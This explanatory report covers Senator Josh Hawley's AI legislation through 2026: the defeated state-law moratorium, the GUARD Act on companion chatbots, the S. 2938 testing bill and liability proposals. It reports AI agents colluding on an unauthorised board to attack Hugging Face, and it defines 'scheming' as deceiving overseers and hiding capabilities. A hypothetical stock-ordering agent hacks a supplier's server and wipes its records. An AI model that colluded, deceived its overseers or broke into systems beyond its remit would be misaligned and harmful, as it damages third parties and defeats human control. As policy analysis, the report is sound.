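On June 6, Hawley's office confirmed that he was drafting an amendment with Democrats to remove Cruz's provision, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025). He would force a vote if the provision was still in the bill when it reached the floor. The threat was serious because Republicans held 53 seats, so four of them could remove the provision by voting with every Democrat. Andrews counted four Republicans who had vocally opposed it from the start.

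Senators other than Hawley led the amendment that passed. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had campaigned against the moratorium for weeks and introduced an amendment with Ed Markey on June 30. Blackburn then abandoned her compromise less than a day after striking it and joined Cantwell. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes her statement that the compromise could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Hawley voted for the amendment, but Inside Privacy named only Blackburn, Cantwell, Markey and Susan Collins as sponsors.

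Early on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against. The margin overstates senators' opposition to the idea. Cruz himself voted for removal after the deal collapsed, and a few weeks earlier NOTUS had found most Republican senators receptive to the provision's aims.

### The case for a single national rule

Supporters of the ban pointed first to the number of state laws. MultiState was tracking 1,064 state AI bills in 2025, and Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* counted nearly 100 state AI laws that would stay in force after the vote. A company that offers the same chatbot everywhere might have to write different disclosures, run different audits and keep different records for each state. It might instead follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, which would let legislators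 in California or Colorado decide what people in Missouri can use. A small company would find compliance harder to afford than Google would.

Cruz also cited the Commerce Clause, which lets Congress regulate trade between states, and called AI "quintessentially commerce between the states". Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota told NOTUS that a "hodgepodge" of state rules would slow development and give America's adversaries an advantage. Trump has made the same argument about China. Representative Jay Obernolte of California, who championed the House text, presented it as a step towards a national standard, and the trade association TechNet said a pause would give Congress time to write one.

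The Commerce Clause allows Congress to override state AI laws, but that does not settle whether Congress should do so before it has written anything to replace them. Blackburn made this point on the Senate floor when she listed the online privacy and AI bills that Congress had failed to pass. TechNet's argument also supports the opposite conclusion, because companies protected from state rules for ten years would have less reason to accept federal ones.

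The cost argument is strongest for laws that govern how developers build and test their systems, but weak for many others. A law against posting a fake nude costs a model's developer nothing, and most of the 1,064 bills were never going to pass. Rounds did not estimate how much state laws would slow development, and American companies have kept producing leading models with those laws in force.

Colorado's experience offers some support to both sides. Its 2024 AI Act, the law that supporters of the moratorium most often cited, placed broad duties on companies that build or use AI for important decisions. xAI and the US Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a milder law based on notices to consumers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado came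 to see its original law as too burdensome and corrected it without a national ban, though under federal pressure.

### What was at stake in Missouri

Missouri had few AI-specific laws for a federal ban to block in mid-2025. Its revenge-porn statute and its consumer protection law, the MMPA, apply generally, and MultiState expected laws of both kinds to survive. Even under a ban, Andrew Bailey could therefore have sent the chatbot letters that he sent eight days after the Senate vote. A company might have replied that using consumer law to police a chatbot's rankings was a way of regulating an AI model.

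The ban would have had a larger effect on laws that Missouri had yet to pass. MultiState thought the House text would probably block required labels on political deepfakes, which several Missouri bills proposed. The text appears to have exempted provisions that carry criminal penalties, so a labelling rule enforced by a misdemeanor charge might have survived, while the civil penalties in Senator Schroer's bill would have been vulnerable. The same exemption would probably have protected Missouri's 2026 law against disclosing an intimate digital depiction, which is a crime under that law. The law could also be defended on the ground that it punishes the person who shares an image and places no requirements on AI systems.

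A federal ban would have been more likely to block HB 1887, because the bill's rule against advertising AI as a therapist and its right to sue over AI-made explicit images both singled out AI and relied on civil penalties or damages. The Blackburn–Cruz compromise might have preserved the right to sue as a protection of people's likenesses, if a court found the burden on AI acceptable. Under Cruz's version, Missouri could have enforced all of these measures by turning down the broadband money.

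Missouri's attorneys general did not join the main campaigns to protect this authority. Forty attorneys general signed a letter against the moratorium in May 2025, but Bailey did not. Hanaway appears not to have joined a similar letter in November. Neither seems to have given a public reason.

### The defence bill and Trump's order

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They hoped to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Hawley, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, were among the Republicans who resisted, according to NewsNation's *Trump signs order to fight state AI laws*. The bill text lawmakers published on December 7 did not include preemption.

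Four days later Trump signed Executive Order 14365. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law, so this one relied on pressure:

- The attorney general had to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to identify state laws that conflict with the administration's policy.
- States with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to BEAD money left over after the building of broadband networks.

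The funding threat resembled Cruz's plan but was made without a vote of Congress. According to PBS, the order also called for a national framework that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety and states' own use of AI. These exceptions covered much of what Hawley cared about. In his January interview with Axios, he did not attack Trump and said the two had discussed child safety and the effect of data centres on electricity bills.

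ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the order. Missouri, for example, created its deepfake offence in April.

### Narrower proposals in 2026

On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a four-page framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Axios' *Sen. Hawley says AI profits don't justify "destroying children's lives"* (2026) reports that Hawley saw "a lot to work with" in it, particularly on children's online safety. His response is consistent with the view that he objects less to federal rules than to banning state laws without setting federal ones.

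In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which laws like Colorado's would be invalid where they conflict with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. Broadband Breakfast reported that the statement was still a proposal in late November.

The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, comes from the House. In June Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Their bill would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. It would preserve general laws, protections for minors and rules for people and businesses that use AI. It would still allow Missouri's deepfake offence and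 most of what HB 1887 proposed. Hawley appears to have made no public comment on either the draft or the bill.

A separate Senate plan would go further in regulating companies. It would require developers to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Cruz was negotiating it with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The talks had stalled by the end of September, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Hawley was then pressing for a vote on his own bill for federal testing of AI systems, and does not seem to have taken a public position on the plan.

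As of early December 2026, no federal statute generally bans state AI laws, and Republicans are about to lose control of Congress. Trahan has since proposed changing the FRONTIER Act to "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. That would meet Hawley's main objection to the 2025 moratorium. But it would give companies much less of the uniformity they wanted, and someone would still have to decide which state laws are more protective.

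## What federal AI rules has Hawley proposed, and how far have they got?

Usually with a Democratic partner, Hawley has proposed federal rules on chatbots for children, testing of the most powerful AI systems, liability for harm, and data centres. None has become law. Of the AI bills he has introduced in the current Congress, only the companion chatbot bill appears to have cleared a committee.

Hawley's main partner is Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. In 2023 Blumenthal chaired a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on technology, and Hawley was its senior Republican. They held hearings on AI, starting in May with OpenAI's Sam Altman, who suggested that a federal agency should license the most capable models. In June they introduced a short bill to remove Section 230 immunity from claims over generative AI. Hawley tried to pass it in December without a recorded vote, which any senator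 can prevent, and Ted Cruz objected. In September the two had also published a broader framework, under which an independent body would license developers of advanced models and people could sue over harm, but the licensing plan remained an outline.

Hawley also co-sponsored Amy Klobuchar's bill against deceptive AI content about federal candidates. A committee approved the bill in May 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it. Missouri's own election deepfake bill was stalling around the time of the committee vote.

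### Children and companion chatbots

In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines let its chatbots flirt with children. Hawley opened an inquiry the next day and demanded drafts of the guidelines and the names of the people responsible for them. Meta said the passages allowing this were mistakes and that it had removed them.

At his hearing a month later, Megan Garcia testified about her son Sewell, who killed himself at 14 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Matthew Raine testified about his son Adam, who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before he died at 16. Both families had sued. Garcia's is the Florida suit that raised the question of whether chatbot output is protected speech.

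Hawley introduced the GUARD Act on October 28, 2025, with bereaved parents present, according to his office's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025). Nineteen senators, including Blumenthal and six Republicans, have since co-sponsored it. The version now before the Senate, *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would bar minors from companion chatbots, which simulate friendship, romance or emotional support.

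The ban depends on age checks. On the day the law took effect, a company would have to freeze every account on its companion chatbot and reopen only those whose users proved they were adults. New users would face the same check, and the company would have to repeat it periodically. Users could prove their age with a government ID or with age information that a bank, an app store or the maker of a phone's operating system had already verified, but not by typing in a birth date. Companies could not sell or share data collected for these checks.

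All general chatbots would have to disclose at the start of each conversation that they are not human, and they could not claim to be a licensed therapist, doctor or lawyer. The bill would also make it a crime to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or induces them to commit suicide, self-harm or violence. The maximum penalty would be a fine of $250,000 per offence, with no prison term. Breaking the age-check or disclosure rules would carry a civil penalty of up to the same amount. State attorneys general, including Missouri's, could ask a court to stop violations but could not collect damages.

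The original bill required age checks for every general chatbot, so an adult would have had to prove their age to ask ChatGPT for a recipe. The digital rights group EFF objected that the bill's definitions could cover customer-service bots, search summaries and research tools. The Judiciary Committee's rewrite addressed much of this objection by limiting the age checks to companions and defining a companion more narrowly. But the new definition still includes a chatbot that simulates an emotional interaction and responds to "emotional disclosures from the user". A general assistant that comforts a teenager after a breakup might qualify, so a cautious company might check everyone's age anyway. That would burden adults who lack identification or want to ask about a private matter anonymously.

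The free-speech objection to the GUARD Act is that its ban on AI companions for minors would keep teenagers from mostly lawful conversations. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. In 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, but it relied on the state's power to keep sexual material from children. The act's rules on sexual conversations therefore look easier to defend than its ban on all companions. A court might also decide that chatbot output is not speech, which would help the sponsors.

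The technology policy think tank ITIF still opposed the narrower version. In *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), it argued that a blanket ban ignores the difference in maturity between a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old, and it preferred more transparency and better parental controls. It also complained that the bill would leave the patchwork of state laws in place. Hawley would probably see that as a strength, since the bill preserves state laws that are at least as protective.

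The sponsors replied to critics that the bill was "incredibly modest", partly because it did not let families sue, according to Roll Call's *Senators unveil bipartisan chatbot child safety bill* (2025). Hawley also told reporters that more enforcement tools were needed. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he described the bill as a simple rule against targeting AI companions at children. The bill goes further than that, because minors would lose access whether or not a company had targeted them, and adults would have to prove their age.

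The Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the rewritten bill on April 30, 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Sen. Josh Hawley's office. It went onto the Senate's calendar on May 11, which allowed the majority leader to call it up for debate. There is no sign of a vote by early December. In August another Senate committee approved four competing child-safety proposals, which conflict with a package that the House had already passed and that several senators called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

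Meanwhile, Hawley has continued to investigate companies. In October 2026 he and Blumenthal asked Google to explain its marketing to children in classrooms, according to the St. Louis Post-Dispatch's *Josh Hawley continues push against AI companies' inroads into schools* (2026).

### Testing the most powerful systems

S. 2938, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, replaces their earlier licensing plan with compulsory testing. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) covers any AI system whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations, a scale that only the largest developers reach. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked, used the same threshold for its reporting rules. The bill would work as follows:

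1. Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Energy sets up a testing programme.
2. Every developer of a covered system must take part, from the point at which it takes steps to begin training. If the department asks, the developer must hand over its code, training data and model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves.
3. The department tests the system, partly in secret, and tries to defeat its safeguards as a skilled attacker would. It then gives the developer a report on the risks.
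4. A developer that has not joined the programme and supplied what the department requested may not release the system outside the company. Publishing it as open source counts as release. The fine for violating either duty is at least $1 million a day.
5. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary recommends a permanent system of oversight to Congress, including licensing requirements. The programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

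The tests are meant to estimate how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The bill's definition covers loss of control; a risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group will turn the system into a weapon; threats to critical infrastructure; "scheming", which means deceiving the people in charge, for example by hiding what the system can do; a significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and healthy labour markets; and attempts at any of these. Some of these categories are too broad to guide a test. Loss of control includes any behaviour contrary to instructions, which would cover an ordinary software fault, and no laboratory test can show whether a model will erode the labour market.

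The bill sets no standard that a system must meet before release, so a developer that took part and supplied its materials could release a system even if the department's report found it dangerous. The bill would give the government information and leave decisions about dangerous models to a later Congress. To inform those decisions, the department would have to prepare options that include nationalising the development of "artificial superintelligence", meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks and might escape their control.

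Developers could reasonably worry about handing over model weights, which are among their most valuable secrets. The Department of Energy has long experience with classified work from overseeing the nuclear weapons laboratories, but a central collection of weights would still attract foreign spies.

In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). They cited attacks by groups of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The best known was the July attack on Hugging Face. An investigation by the research group METR found that more than 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 carried out the attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright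 Tremaine (2026).

That incident is a stronger argument for outside testing than for the bill's ban on release. OpenAI was still testing the models internally, so the ban would not have prevented the attack. Earlier government tests might have exposed the danger, but the bill does not require the department to finish testing a model before a company uses it internally.

S. 2938 went to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, and the wtfvote.us tracker page *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists no action since. The letter does not appear to have led to a vote.

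### Who pays when an AI system does harm

On the day he introduced the testing bill, Hawley joined Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, in introducing the AI LEAD Act. It would treat AI systems as products, so that people could sue over a harmful chatbot. Hawley compared this to parents suing over a defective toy car. Developers could face claims for defective design, failure to warn, broken promises about the product and strict liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Both individuals and state attorneys general could sue.

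A business that deploys someone else's AI would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* adds that a company could not use its terms of service to make customers waive their rights under the bill.

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that orders stock for shops. A supplier's price list is behind a password, so the agent breaks into the supplier's server and wipes its records. If the law required recklessness, the supplier would have to prove that the company knew of a serious risk and ignored it, perhaps by showing that the agent had broken into locked systems in the company's own tests. Under strict liability, the supplier would need to prove only that the agent was defective and unreasonably dangerous and that it caused the loss, even if the company had tested it carefully.

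Strict liability makes it easier for victims to recover their losses, and it puts the cost on the company best placed to prevent them. But courts would have to decide what makes a general-purpose system "defective" when it can do thousands of tasks and sometimes fails at many of them. The bill-summary site ModernAction lists that uncertainty as an objection, along with the cost to small developers and the fear that companies would build their AI in countries with looser rules. The bill was still in the Judiciary Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*.

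The agent attacks gave Hawley a new reason to pursue liability. As chairman of a Homeland Security subcommittee, he opened an investigation into OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face attack. He called the company's conduct "reckless" and sent Altman 16 questions to answer by October 1, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. He also invited Altman to a September 30 hearing. Altman declined, and OpenAI pointed out that the invitation had arrived only the Friday before, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

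The witnesses at that hearing agreed that agents were dangerous but proposed different remedies. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, thought state injury law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers could already be applied to some AI companies. He warned that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a test written for human criminals, and urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety group Apollo Research, wanted outside evaluators to work inside companies during development and internal use, which would address the gap in S. 2938. He also wanted companies to keep the written reasoning that agents produce as they work.

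Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, doubted that such measures would be enough. He gave a 50 percent chance that companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028 and asked the government to move computing power away from that work, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese report on the hearing. Kurt Gaudette, of the security firm Dragos, described a more ordinary danger, citing a case in which an AI model guided an attacker towards a water utility's control network, where the attacker tried to log in more than 2,800 times.

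Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, then introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. 葉 reported that the operator of an agent would face criminal and civil liability if it knew the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to adopt reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy said executives might go to prison.

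The test for developers is less demanding than the "reckless design" Hawley described before introducing the bill. Any developer of a leading model should know that it can hack, so most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. Reasonableness is a normal question in a civil suit but a vague basis for a prison sentence. In the stock-ordering example, the supplier would have a good case if the company had put no limits on the agent's access to outside systems, and a much weaker one if a well-designed limit had failed. There is no sign of a committee vote on the bill.

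### Jobs, personal data and electricity

Hawley's other AI bills deal mainly with economic costs. One with Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would make large companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. Another, with Blumenthal, would let people sue anyone who uses their personal data or copyrighted work without clear consent, Townhall reported. That bill had not left the Judiciary Committee by June 2026. The GRID Act, also with Blumenthal, would require data centres to have their own power supply so that households do not pay for it. In November 2026 Hawley called for a national pause on data centre construction, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). The economist Matt Hasan told the magazine that Hawley had identified a real problem but that a pause was "a blunt and economically costly response".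 The GRID Act is a narrower remedy, since it would let construction continue if developers paid for the power.

### The split with Trump and the loss of the Senate

Trump has moved in the opposite direction from Hawley. In September 2026 he called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax" and praised data centres as a historic engine of growth. On September 29, the day before Hawley's hearing, he hosted AI executives who signed safety commitments he described as "morally binding". House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering American innovation with regulation.

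Most Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee also stressed competition with China. Joni Ernst of Iowa said the country must keep developing its capabilities and not fall behind, and Rick Scott of Florida made the same point repeatedly. Their argument has some force against a pause on data centres, which would directly limit the computing power available to American companies. It is weaker against S. 2938, whose secret tests and document requests would take up staff time but which lets a cooperative developer release its model whatever the tests find. It hardly applies to the GUARD Act, because keeping 14-year-olds away from companion chatbots would do little to slow research. That may be one reason Republicans who reject broader regulation, such as Tom Cotton of Arkansas, have co-sponsored it.

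Republicans lost their Senate majority in the November 2026 election, and Hawley urged them to pass AI legislation before Democrats take over in January. As of early December, none of his AI bills appears to have received a floor vote in the post-election session. Any that do not pass both chambers before the new Congress opens on January 3, 2027, will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

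Hawley will then lose his subcommittee chairmanship, and with it the power to call hearings like the one on September 30. His bills might do better under Democrats. A Democrat will replace Cruz as chair of the committee where S. 2938 is pending, and Blumenthal and Murphy will be in the majority. But Durbin, Hawley's partner on the AI LEAD Act, is retiring, and Democrats may prefer to pass their own bills. Most legislation will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto bills until his term ends in January 2029.
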